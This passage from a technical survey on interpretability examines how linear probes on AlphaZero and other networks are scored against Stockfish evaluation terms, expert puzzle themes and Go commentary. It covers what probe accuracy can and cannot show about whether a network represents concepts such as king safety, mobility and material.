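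### Later networks

Researchers outside DeepMind cannot repeat the analysis on the same network, because McGrath and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to share the code, parameters or activations. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) argues for using large open-source chess models instead. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later applied Stockfish 8's terms to another AlphaZero network, and *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied them to Leela Chess Zero.

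Other studies have kept the general approach but changed the labels or the probe. Pálsson and Björnsson took their labels from Stockfish 14.1. *Maia-2* (2024), a study of a network that predicts human moves at different skill levels, follows the AlphaZero study in using sparse probes and r² for numerical concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) tests the same network for 172 yes-or-no concepts, 40 of which follow those of McGrath and colleagues. Its labels come only from facts that a program can read directly from the board, not from engine evaluations.

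## What "the network contains the concept" can mean

Suppose a probe predicts Stockfish's king-safety score well from one of AlphaZero's layers. Saying that the network therefore contains the concept of king safety could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about a layer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the score | Some reader, however complicated, can predict the score from them better than by guessing |
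| A simple probe can read the score | A linear probe predicts it on positions it has not seen |
| The network computes something that agrees with the score on new kinds of position | The same probe, without retraining, still works on positions unlike its training positions |
| The network's choices depend on it | Changing that part of the activations changes moves or evaluations in the way the concept predicts |

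The r² values in the AlphaZero study support the claim about a simple probe. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on unseen positions, but these came from the same database of human games as the training positions, so the results are little evidence of how the probes would perform on new kinds of position.

A researcher could test a probe on new kinds of position by editing the board so that the label changes for a known reason. Suppose two white knights attack the area around Black's king, four squares there are poorly defended, and White's queen stands idle in a far corner. The main parts of Stockfish 12's formula give a danger of 324 + 740 = 1,064 and a middlegame penalty of 276. Removing the queen lowers the danger by 873 to 191 and the penalty to 8. If a probe follows the formula, its output should drop too. Its output should also change if the queen stays and the knights retreat,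 while the output of a probe that mostly detects queens would not.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran this kind of test on a network that controls a robot. A linear probe predicted their concept, task progress (the share of a task's time still remaining), with an r² of 0.95. But when they changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple and kept the camera images the same, the probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably picked up a signal from the images only. A second probe, trained at a later layer and partly on swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, but its r² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

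They also tried to make the robot act as if it were further along in the task by adding the probe's progress signal to the activations. The readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the signal cannot steer the network. However, the signal they added was the one that did not depend on the instruction, so a better one might still affect the actions.

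A network can easily carry information that it never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Such leftovers are likely in AlphaZero because its blocks copy their input forward. A network can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. Swapping in some middle-layer activations from another image changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. AlphaZero's moves may therefore depend on king safety even if a probe for it fails.

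### Why carrying information is a nearly empty claim

Stockfish computes its king-safety score from the board, and AlphaZero's input describes the board completely, so the input determines the label. A powerful enough probe could predict the label perfectly without the network, by running Stockfish's code on the piece planes.

No layer can improve on that. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules it out:

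I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X).

Here C is the label, X is the input and Z is a layer's activations. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

McGrath and colleagues note that layers can lose information. AlphaZero's blocks set negative numbers to zero and cap the rest at 15, so two positions could in principle produce identical activations. This is probably rare, even in a network with random weights, because each layer has 16,384 numbers. If it never happens, every layer holds the same information about king safety as the board does, whether or not the network has been trained.

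Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made the same argument about BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Pimentel and colleagues also recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of that information. This advice doesn't help with engine labels, because the best possible probe would reconstruct the board, run a copy of Stockfish's evaluation, and score 1 at every layer that keeps positions distinct.

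### Information for a limited reader

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and should define this more rigorously. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a suitable definition earlier that year. They begin with intercepted messages in code. In theory the messages reveal the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot do that computation. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted readers:

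I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z).

H_V(C) is the smallest average error that any reader in V can achieve in predicting the label without the activations, and H_V(C | Z) is the smallest with them. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct label. If V includes every possible reader, the difference between the two quantities is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

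Xu and colleagues prove that usable information equals r² times the variance of the label for linear probes whose errors are assumed to have a fixed typical size. If the label has a variance of 400 and the best linear probe has an average squared error of 100, the usable information is 300 and r² is 0.75. This equality holds only approximately for the sparse probes in the AlphaZero study, because the sparsity penalty can keep them from reaching the best linear fit.

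A linear probe can sometimes predict a label from one layer that no linear probe could predict from the layer before. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the next layer keeps both activations and also computes their product, ab, the label equals a + b − 2ab, a weighted sum of the three, so r² rises to 1. The new layer adds no information, but it does the part of the calculation that a linear probe cannot. McGrath and colleagues suggest understanding AlphaZero's layers this way.

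The drawback is that whether the network "contains" a concept now depends on the choice of probe. A probe that could multiply two activations would have scored 1 on the earlier layer as well. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the eye in *Use and usability*. Signals from the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, and that person's brain can decode it, but a simple decoder cannot. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats decodability as a matter of degree that depends on how complex the decoder is and how much data it needs.

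One way to make the choice of probe less arbitrary is to give it the same structure as the part of the network that reads the layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) did this for language models in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, using a probe structured like an attention head, the component that combines information from several words. They estimated that specifying the grammatical structure of an English sentence takes 31.2 bits on average, and their probe extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT. A more restricted probe extracted only 23, and an untrained model did not give comparable results. But BERT's own attention heads did not produce patterns that closely resembled grammatical structure, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude only that the model could use the information.

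Their principle counts against using the usual linear probe on AlphaZero. Each block computes its output for a square from that square and its near neighbours, using the same filters everywhere on the board, whereas the probe reads all 64 squares at once with separate weights for each. The probe is a more plausible stand-in for the value head, which turns the whole board into one number. A high r² at the last layer is therefore better evidence than the same r² halfway through that the network could use the score.

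### Harding's criteria, applied to king safety

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain recordings. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against a common inference they call the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that this is false. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, though few people would say that the tree uses them to represent its age.

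The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns a stricter account of representation into tests for neural networks. On this account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

Harding counts the information criterion as met when a probe's error on unseen inputs is below some threshold. The AlphaZero study provides this kind of evidence, although McGrath and colleagues point out that no r² value definitely establishes that a concept is present. Harding's definitions also assume a finite set of labels, so a researcher would have to sort king-safety scores into bands such as "safe", "exposed" and "under attack".

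To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes changing the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties keep nearly the same predictions. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, the change should make every plausible probe for the property less certain. If the network then performs worse in a way that fits the property, it was using the information. For king safety, the value head should start to overrate positions with an exposed king, and the policy head should miss defensive moves. Evaluations of endings with only kings and pawns should hardly change, and if they change a lot, the intervention has probably damaged something else. Researchers have tried cruder versions of this test on game-playing networks.

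King safety is especially hard to vary while keeping other properties fixed. Stockfish 12 adds the enemy's mobility advantage to king danger, so a change in mobility can change king safety by definition. Harding accepts that if no intervention can separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

The misrepresentation criterion concerns the system's failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that judges whether two inputs are the same. When the network treats two different inputs as the same and therefore answers wrongly, it is natural to say that it has misrepresented them. Harding's test is to shift the activations until probes read the correct label, then check whether the output improves. Suppose White is about to be checkmated, but AlphaZero rates the position as good for White and a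 probe reads White's king as safe. If shifting the activations until the probe reads "under attack" lowers the evaluation, the original activations misrepresented king safety.

With engine labels, though, the "correct" label is whatever Stockfish's formula gives. If shifting the activations towards Stockfish's score made AlphaZero's evaluations worse, the network's own measure of danger may have been better, provided the shift disrupted nothing else. The test could therefore help distinguish a network that lacks the concept from one that measures it differently, which r² alone cannot do.

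*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims less general. This objection applies to AlphaZero because it has two output heads. On Harding's account, it might represent king safety for predicting results but not for choosing moves, and each claim would need its own experiment. The separate experiments seem worthwhile, because the two heads could easily draw on different parts of the activations.

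### A word, an idea and a formula

None of these tests checks whether the label matches the concept it names. Players mean different things by "king safety", but Stockfish 8's king-safety term is one particular function, and a probe measures agreement only with that function.

McGrath and colleagues count any function of the position as a concept. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* defines a concept more narrowly as a unit of knowledge, free of irrelevant detail, that one agent can pass to another to help it with a task. By that definition, Stockfish's formula would qualify only if someone showed that learning it helps another player or program.

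Many other functions could equally be called "king safety". Stockfish 12 gives an attacking queen a far lower weight than an attacking knight, and partly compensates with large bonuses for safe queen checks. If a network treated a nearby queen as the most dangerous attacker, its output would often differ from that label, and it might well estimate the danger more accurately. Stockfish's own NNUE may be an example, since probes for king safety score low on it.

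A high score can mislead too. Suppose 80% of the variance in Stockfish's king-safety label comes from things any sensible measure would include, and 20% from unrelated peculiarities of Stockfish. A network that captured the shared part perfectly and none of the peculiarities would give an r² of 0.8. To reach 0.95, it would also have to capture about three-quarters of the peculiarities. Above 0.8, a higher score would show only a closer resemblance to Stockfish. Nobody knows what this threshold is for the real label.

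Engine labels still have advantages that are hard to match. They are easy to produce and consistent, and anyone can read the formula to find out why a position received its score, which is impossible with a score based on a grandmaster's intuition.

These advantages matter most for the more demanding tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues had no true label for a robot's progress after they swapped the instruction, so they assumed it had made none, and they think this assumption partly explains why r² fell to 0.33. A chess researcher can move a knight, run Stockfish again and get the exact score for the edited position almost instantly. The same run also scores mobility, threats and most other terms. Harding's test of use needs these scores to check that an intervention on king safety has not affected those other terms.

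## Where engine labels go wrong

An engine label can fail to match the concept it is named after for several reasons.

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Scoring a position in the middle of an exchange | The label counts White as a queen down, although White is about to recapture |
| Debatable weights | Two players see the same threats but disagree about which one matters most |
| Differences between versions | An attack on the king counts in the endgame in one version of Stockfish but not in another |
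| Terms that are usually zero | The queens term changes only when something is wrong with a queen |
| Cut-offs | The 5% of positions with the highest mobility scores count as "mobile" and the rest do not |

### Positions in the middle of an exchange

In a game, Stockfish's search plays out any exchange before it applies the handcrafted evaluation, but researchers who collect labels run the evaluation without the search. If Black's queen has just captured White's and White can recapture, a plain piece count puts White nine points behind, although the material will be level after the recapture.

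McGrath and colleagues found this error by looking at the positions where a probe did worst. The probe predicted Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained AlphaZero network. They computed the squared difference between prediction and label for each of 30,000 test positions and picked out those above the 99.95th percentile, which leaves about 15. In 12 of them the prediction favoured White more than the label did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often without giving up anything in return.

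They attribute the pattern to a difference between the two searches. AlphaZero's search, unlike Stockfish's, does not play out exchanges before it calls the network, so the network itself has to account for the next capture. The activations and the probe's prediction therefore probably reflected that Black's queen was about to be captured. If White was to move in these positions, as seems likely, the prediction was closer to the truth than the label.

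A probe can improve on the labels it was trained on because most training positions are quiet, and in those the label and the network's own assessment largely agree. The probe's weights mainly fit those positions. Positions where a queen is about to be captured are too rare to change the weights much, so the probe applies what it learned from quiet positions, and its prediction is far from the label.

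The pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if White could take Black's queen in one position out of ten, the chance of this being true in all twelve of a random set of positions would be one in a trillion. McGrath and colleagues also report that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cut-off. On a map of the activations that places similar positions close together, the outliers clustered. Many clusters of positions with extreme Stockfish scores contained no outliers, so an extreme score alone does not explain the similarity.

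The analysis does not show how much of the probe's total error comes from exchanges, and nobody has published that figure for AlphaZero. The largest errors were likely to involve queens because capturing a queen changes the score the most. Suppose the total score has a variance of 16 (in pawns squared) and the probe has an r² of 0.75, so its average squared error is 4. Fifteen positions with an error of nine pawns each add only 0.04 to that average. Smaller exchanges could matter far more. If one position in ten comes halfway through a trade of knights or bishops, with an error of three pawns, those positions add 0.9, nearly a quarter of the total error.

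The same problem can affect studies that use engine labels without a probe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures which concepts a Leela network's moves promote. The researchers calculate how much each legal move changes a Stockfish 8 term, then average these changes, weighted by the network's move probabilities. If Stockfish overrates king safety by the same amount before and after a move, the error cancels, but an exchange error remains because the capture creates it. When a knight takes a protected bishop, the score no longer includes the bishop's threats, but it does not yet account for the recapture. The researchers call the terms "proxies" and list the restriction to one-step evaluations among the study's limitations.

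### Quiet positions and deeper searches

The usual remedy is to keep only quiet positions. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) applies such a filter to training data for a small evaluation network. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) has Stockfish 18 play on for both sides until it reaches a quiet position, 6 to 16 half-moves later, and then evaluates the start and end positions again with a deeper search.

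Another option is to check that the score has settled. To select positions that Stockfish 18 rates as equal, *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) searched each candidate to increasing depths, up to 28. The last three scores had to agree within half a pawn, and the final one had to be within a tenth of a pawn of zero. Of 7,465 candidates that had passed a shallower check, 1,661 qualified.

A deeper search can correct the total score but not the separate terms, because it returns one number for the whole position. A researcher who wants a better king-safety label has to discard unsettled positions or take the term from the end of the exchange, when the board has already changed. Threats and king safety probably vary most in sharp positions, so a filter that removes those positions also removes much of the variation the probe is supposed to predict.

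### Weights and versions

McGrath and colleagues distinguish concepts that record a fact, such as whether rooks contest an open file, from those that involve judgement. The threats term does both, since it detects threats and gives each a value that someone chose.

Debatable values do not always hurt a probe. Suppose there are two kinds of threat, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and each have a variance of 1. Stockfish's label is 2x₁ + x₂, but the network would rather weight them as x₁ + 2x₂. If the layer still stores x₁ and x₂ separately, a linear probe can apply Stockfish's weights and reach an r² of 1. If the layer has kept only the network's own sum, the best r² is

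(2·1 + 1·2)² / (5 · 5) = 0.64.

A difference in weights therefore lowers the score only after the network has merged the parts. A researcher can investigate a low score for threats by probing for each part separately at the same layer. If all the parts score well, the values Stockfish assigns are probably not the cause of the low score, and a penalty on the probe's weights becomes a more likely cause. For concepts that a probe predicts well in half of all positions and badly in the other half, McGrath and colleagues similarly suggest finding out what the well-predicted positions have in common and redefining the concept accordingly.

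The choice of engine version can matter as much as the weights. Under Stockfish 12's formula, a king danger of 1,000 carries a penalty of 244 points in the middlegame and 62 in the endgame, which blend to 153 halfway between the two phases. If king danger counted only in the middlegame, as it did before May 2017, the penalty would be 122 at the halfway point and 0 in a pure endgame. The two versions would therefore agree closely on crowded boards but not at all about attacks in the endgame. Labelling the same positions with both versions and calculating the r² between the two sets of labels would show how much a probe score depends on the choice of version.

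### Terms that are usually zero

Many terms apply only in certain positions. The passed-pawns term is zero unless one side has a passed pawn, and the queens term, a penalty for an exposed queen, is probably zero most of the time.

For such labels, r² mostly measures how well the probe detects when the term applies. For example, a label might be 0 in 95% of positions and average 100 in the others, with a standard deviation of 20 among those non-zero values. Its variance is 495, of which 475 comes from the gap between 0 and 100 and only 20 from differences among the non-zero values. A probe that predicts 100 whenever the term applies and 0 otherwise has an r² of 0.96, although it does not distinguish among the non-zero values at all. Reporting how well the probe detects non-zero labels and, separately, its r² among them would be more informative.

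A label that is always zero can go unnoticed in a set of results. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the researchers labelled 30,000 positions with Stockfish 8. They counted each concept as present in the 5% of positions where its label scored highest and absent in the rest. They then looked for a direction in AlphaZero's activations that ranked positions with the concept above positions without it. The reported score is the share of unseen pairs ranked correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

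Six of the labels have identical scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the four layers tested. They are the endgame values of space and queens, each for White, for Black and for the difference between the two. The match is unlikely to be chance. All six labels are probably zero in every position, which would make the "top 5%" an arbitrary set of tied positions, and the same set for each label. The researchers do not say this, but the endgame value of space is also always zero in Stockfish 12.

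The headline result, an average of 0.76 over all 96 labels at layer 19, rises to 0.79 without these six. Three more labels score 0.0 at that layer, including White's phased king safety, which scores 1.0 at the other three layers. The labels are the same at every layer, so the 0.0 scores probably come from failed fitting. Without those three labels as well, the average is 0.82.

### From scores to yes or no

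Labeling only the top 5% of scores as positive also makes the concept depend on the sample. A knight and two rooks might be unusually mobile for an endgame but far from the top 5% in a database full of middlegames. Two positions with almost equal mobility scores also get opposite labels if the cutoff falls between them.

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* presents a system that writes chess commentary using concepts read from a Leela network. Kim and colleagues scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8 and used the top 5% as positive examples and the bottom 5% as negative ones. They left out the 90% in between to avoid close calls. Linear classifiers trained on the network's last shared layer separated the two groups with an average accuracy of 0.91.

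That test is easier than it looks because the two groups are so far apart. The table below shows how often a probe with a given r² on all positions would be right on the extremes, and how often it would be right about whether a position is above or below average. This assumes that the label and the probe's reading both follow a bell curve and are linearly related.

| r² on all positions | Accuracy, top 5% against bottom 5% | Accuracy, above against below average |
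|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.80 | over 99% | 85% |

On these assumptions, an accuracy of 0.91 corresponds to an r² of only about 0.3, though this is a rough guide because real labels do not follow a bell curve. The low r² matters for the commentary system, which decides what to mention by comparing concept scores before and after a move. Most moves change a score only slightly, somewhere in the middle of the range, where Kim and colleagues did not test the classifiers.

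Ties make some of the individual results hard to interpret. The classifiers for space had 100% accuracy after rounding. In Stockfish 12, space is zero once enough pieces have left the board, so all those positions tie. If version 8 works similarly, the bottom 5% consists of positions with few pieces and the top 5% consists of positions with many. A classifier could then get a perfect score just by counting pieces.

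The problem is reversed for queens. Accuracy was lowest for White's queens, at 0.74. If only 3% of positions carry a penalty, two-fifths of the "bottom 5%" are ordinary positions that score zero, as do those in the top 5%. No classifier could reliably beat 0.80 on such labels. Ties probably don't explain all of the errors, though, because a classifier limited only by ties would recognize nearly all of the top group, and this one recognized 79% of it.

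### The ceiling set by random errors

How much a wrong label lowers a probe's score depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose the label is c + n, where c is the true value of the concept and n is random noise that has nothing to do with the position. Even a network that represents c perfectly contains no information about n. The best possible prediction is therefore c itself, and its average squared error is the variance of the noise. This gives

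r² = 1 − var(n) / (var(c) + var(n)) = var(c) / (var(c) + var(n)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the concept, the ceiling is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Label noise lowers an imperfect probe's r² by the same proportion as a perfect probe's. If a probe would explain a share R of the variance in clean labels, its r² on noisy labels is R times the ceiling, given enough data. For example, a probe that scores 0.6 under a ceiling of 0.8 would score 0.75 on clean labels.

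For yes-or-no concepts with equal numbers of each answer, let e be the share of labels that are randomly flipped. A perfect representation agrees with a fraction 1 − e of the labels. On the rescaled accuracy that McGrath and colleagues use, this becomes

2(1 − e) − 1 = 1 − 2e.

With one label in ten flipped, the ceiling is again 0.8.

Researchers can estimate these ceilings by having two people label the same positions independently. For numerical labels with equally noisy annotators, the correlation between the two sets equals the ceiling, because the sets share only c. For yes-or-no labels, the annotators agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or both are wrong, with probability e². If e is 10%, they agree on 82% of positions.

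### Errors that a probe can learn

None of this works for an engine. Running Stockfish 8 twice produces identical labels, which would suggest that they contain no error. Comparing two versions helps only partly, because they share most of their code and therefore many of their mistakes.

Engine error is a fixed function of the position, so a probe can predict it if the activations encode it in a form the probe can read. The ceiling of 0.8 then no longer applies, and a layer that encodes both the error and the true concept could score 1.

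More training data averages out random noise in the labels and brings the probe closer to the true concept. If the labels contain engine error, though, more data brings the probe closer to the engine's formula, including its mistakes. The 12 queen positions stood out partly because such positions were rare in training. Adding thousands of them might produce a probe that reproduces Stockfish's mistake and has a higher r².

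Label error can also make a better representation look worse. In early layers, a linear probe without a sparsity penalty could read a plain material count exactly, including the nine-point deficit in the middle of a queen exchange. If later layers replace the count with an estimate of the material after the exchange, the probe's r² drops. This may contribute to the declines McGrath and colleagues found in later layers for threats and imbalance.

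Kim and colleagues run into the same ambiguity. They acknowledge that Stockfish's functions are more accurate than the concepts they extract from Leela, but they prefer the extracted concepts, partly because a network stronger than any human may have learned things that the functions leave out. Their accuracy figures count every departure from Stockfish as an error, so they cannot show whether a departure comes from Leela's better knowledge or from a bad classifier. The AlphaZero outliers suggest a way to test this. A researcher could take positions in mid-exchange, let an engine play out the captures, and check whether the probe's original prediction is closer to the static score of the original position or to the score after the captures.

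Classifiers that label text for language-model research can make systematic mistakes of this kind too, usually without a formula that anyone can inspect.

### Labels from chess experts

People can label concepts that no engine has a term for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their main labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 puzzles that experts had sorted by theme. They used six themes, including knight outposts, open files and control of the centre.

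They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces, making memorized openings useless. Annotators rated above 2200, roughly master level, labelled 40 positions for each theme.

The best type of probe reached 77% to 86% accuracy on the standard puzzles, depending on the theme. When probes trained on those puzzles were tested on Chess960, every type was less accurate on every theme, and the best type fell to between 71% and 77%. Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

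Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns and that its deeper layers drift away from human concepts. The drop on Chess960 is consistent but modest, between 1 and 12 percentage points, and the labels could be partly responsible. The Chess960 positions came from different annotators, who may have applied the themes differently. With only 40 examples per theme, the result for any single theme is uncertain by several points. The labels are less likely to explain the fall with depth, since they are the same at every layer.

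Puzzle themes introduce their own errors into the negative examples. A position chosen to illustrate a knight outpost may also contain an open file, so using it as a negative example for open files would mislabel it. Suppose a fifth of the negative examples are mislabeled this way, in a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A perfect detector would then be marked correct on all the positive examples but only 80% of the negative ones, for a measured accuracy of 90%.

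The themes also mean something different from Stockfish's terms. In the Strategic Test Suite, the best move applies the theme, so "knight outpost" probably marks positions where a knight should go to an outpost. Stockfish's knights term rewards a knight that is already on one. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports a score of 0.92 for these puzzles and 0.76 for Stockfish labels, but this does not show that the expert labels are better. For the puzzles, the researchers contrasted AlphaZero's preferred line of play with a worse line from the same position, so a direction that only tracked who is winning could pass that test.

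### Labels from commentary

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its labels from comments on Go games. Volunteers wrote the comments while reviewing games for weaker players, and the dataset has 458,182 comments from 9,524 games on full-size boards. A position counted as positive for a term such as "wall" or "eye" if the comment on it used the word. The researchers trained linear probes on two Go networks, one that imitated human games and one that had learned from self-play.

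For a few concepts they also wrote rules, such as defining a wall as four stones of one colour in a row. This allows an unusually direct comparison, because only the source of the labels differs while the positions and networks stay the same. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The rule-based labels averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network, while the keywords averaged 0.68 and 0.70. For the self-play network, "wall" scored 0.74, "eye" 0.73 and "cut" 0.65.

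Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise in the comments. Reviewers mention things that did not happen in the game, and they leave out common structures because everyone can see them. A short calculation shows how much noise that would take. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong and β the share of negative labels that are wrong. If the mistakes are random,

AUC on noisy labels − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (AUC on correct labels − 0.5).

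If walls would score 0.98 with correct labels, a score of 0.74 requires α + β to be 0.5. This would happen, for example, if 10% of the comments that mention a wall were about boards without one, and 40% of the boards without such a comment contained one. These rates are plausible for something as common as four stones in a row.

But reviewers systematically leave out whatever is too obvious to mention, so a probe trained on their comments partly learns what a teacher would find worth saying. This might help explain why the keywords were easiest to predict from later layers and the rule-based patterns from early ones. Tomlin and colleagues take the keywords to describe more abstract patterns than rules can capture, but later layers may also contain more information about which features matter in the position. The comments are also predictable in unintended ways, since the ordinary word "opponents",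 included as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms.

### What agreement between sources shows

If experts and an engine label the same positions independently and mostly agree, their labels probably reflect the same concept. A probe that predicts both sets is then less likely to be detecting a quirk of either.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the concept has a variance of 1, and two sources have a shared error and an independent error each, all with a variance of 0.25. Their labels correlate at 1.25/1.5, or 0.83, but only 1/1.5, or 0.67, of the variance in either label comes from the concept. Experts who check their judgements with Stockfish could easily share its errors, and the network under study can share them too. The transformer that Lomasov and colleagues examined had learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so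 its agreement with Stockfish's labels would be weaker evidence about chess than AlphaZero's agreement with them.

Disagreement is also ambiguous, because human judgments are often inconsistent. Kim and colleagues asked five experienced players to rate 250 comments on chess moves. The players' agreement was 0.54 on whether a comment was correct and only 0.24 on whether it was relevant, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human labels for a concept like king safety might be no more consistent.

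Engine scores and expert judgments may also measure different things. A deep and stable search rates the positions in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* as equal, yet human results in them favor one side. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw in a drawn endgame. A grandmaster called the move wrong in practice, because Black could have kept playing without risk and hoped for a mistake. Scoring the position as a draw is correct for perfect play, but the grandmaster may be right that playing on is better against people.

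The most useful positions for comparing label sources are those where the sources disagree. A probe trained on Stockfish's king-safety labels can be tested on positions where strong players agree with each other but Stockfish's score clearly differs from their judgment. If the probe's predictions match Stockfish's scores, it has learned the formula's peculiarities along with the concept. If they match the players' judgments, the network probably represents something closer to what players mean by king safety, and the probe's r² on engine labels understates how well the network represents it.

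## Correlated concepts and what a probe really reads

Chess concepts are correlated. In the earlier worked example, removing White's knight lowers White's material by 3 points on the plain count, its endgame mobility from 20 to 0 and its threats score from 14 to 7. It also lowers Black's threats score from 14 to 0, because Black scored those points on squares that the knight attacked. A probe that detects only the missing knight could therefore predict part of the change in all four labels.

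Game phase also makes the labels correlate. Both sides tend to have high mobility and space scores when most pieces are on the board, and these scores shrink as pieces come off. Subtracting Black's score from White's cancels much of this effect, but phase still affects how widely the differences spread. For example, the same king danger lowers a side's score far more in the middlegame than in the endgame.

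Some of the links between terms are written into the code. Stockfish calculates the phase from material, adds the enemy's mobility advantage to king danger, and sets space to zero once enough pieces are off the board. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, features should be independent for tuning, but this is not always easy to arrange, and hidden dependencies make an evaluation hard to maintain. Overlap is less of a problem in an engine, where only the sum of the terms has to be right, than in research that treats each term as the measure of a separate concept.

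### How an absent concept can score 0.64

Suppose a layer encodes material but not mobility, and the two have a correlation of ρ across the positions in a data set. Call mobility a and material b, and rescale both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best a linear probe for mobility can do is multiply b by some weight w, which gives an average squared error of

E[(a − wb)²] = 1 − 2wρ + w².

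This is smallest when w = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². Since the label has a variance of 1,

r² = 1 − (1 − ρ²) = ρ².

With a correlation of 0.8, the probe scores 0.64 for a concept that the layer does not encode. With 0.9, it scores 0.81.

Several weak correlates of a concept can together predict it well. If mobility has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two independent quantities, a linear probe can reach an r² of 0.36 on a layer that encodes one of them and 0.72 on a layer that encodes both.

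The effect is larger for yes-or-no concepts on the scale that McGrath and colleagues use. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) use κ for the share of examples on which two such labels agree. A probe that reads only the wrong label is correct on a fraction κ of examples. If both labels are balanced, the probe's rescaled accuracy is 2κ − 1, which is also the correlation between the labels. Two balanced labels that agree on 90% of positions therefore give a score of 0.8 for an absent concept, whereas numerical labels with the same correlation would give 0.64.

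The AlphaZero study's best-known result, an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score, is open to this objection. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* attributes about 0.57 of the variance in Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation to material. That figure is the average increase in r² when material is added to different sets of other terms. Material alone would probably have a somewhat higher r², because the averaging divides the variance that material shares with other terms between material and those terms. A probe that reads little except material could therefore predict the total score well.

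If material also accounted for 0.57 in the AlphaZero data, the probe would have explained about two-fifths of the remaining variance:

(0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.42.

This is only a rough guide, because the 0.57 comes from Stockfish 14.1 and positions generated by Leela, while the AlphaZero study used Stockfish 8 and human games. Material would account for more in a collection with many lopsided positions and less in one where the sides are usually level.

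The twelve queen positions among the outliers are evidence that AlphaZero's probe did more than count pieces. A plain count would have put White far behind, as Stockfish did, but the probe's predictions were more favourable to White. However, the probe may still have read mostly material, as an estimate of what would be left after the exchange.

### Unseen positions with the same correlation

Testing on unseen positions does not remove the problem, because material and mobility are as closely correlated in test positions from the same database as in the training positions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder, meaning another quantity that varies with it. Their tests on held-out positions show only that the relation between the confounder and the label carries over to new examples.

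The probe from the derivation learned to predict mobility as 0.8 times material, so it can fail when the correlation between the two changes. If the correlation is ρ′ in a new set of positions and the variances stay at 1, the probe's score becomes 1.6ρ′ − 0.64.

| Correlation in the test positions | r² of the probe that reads only material |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.64 |

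Where mobility and material are unrelated, this probe would do worse than always guessing the average. A probe that reads mobility itself would score the same in every row.

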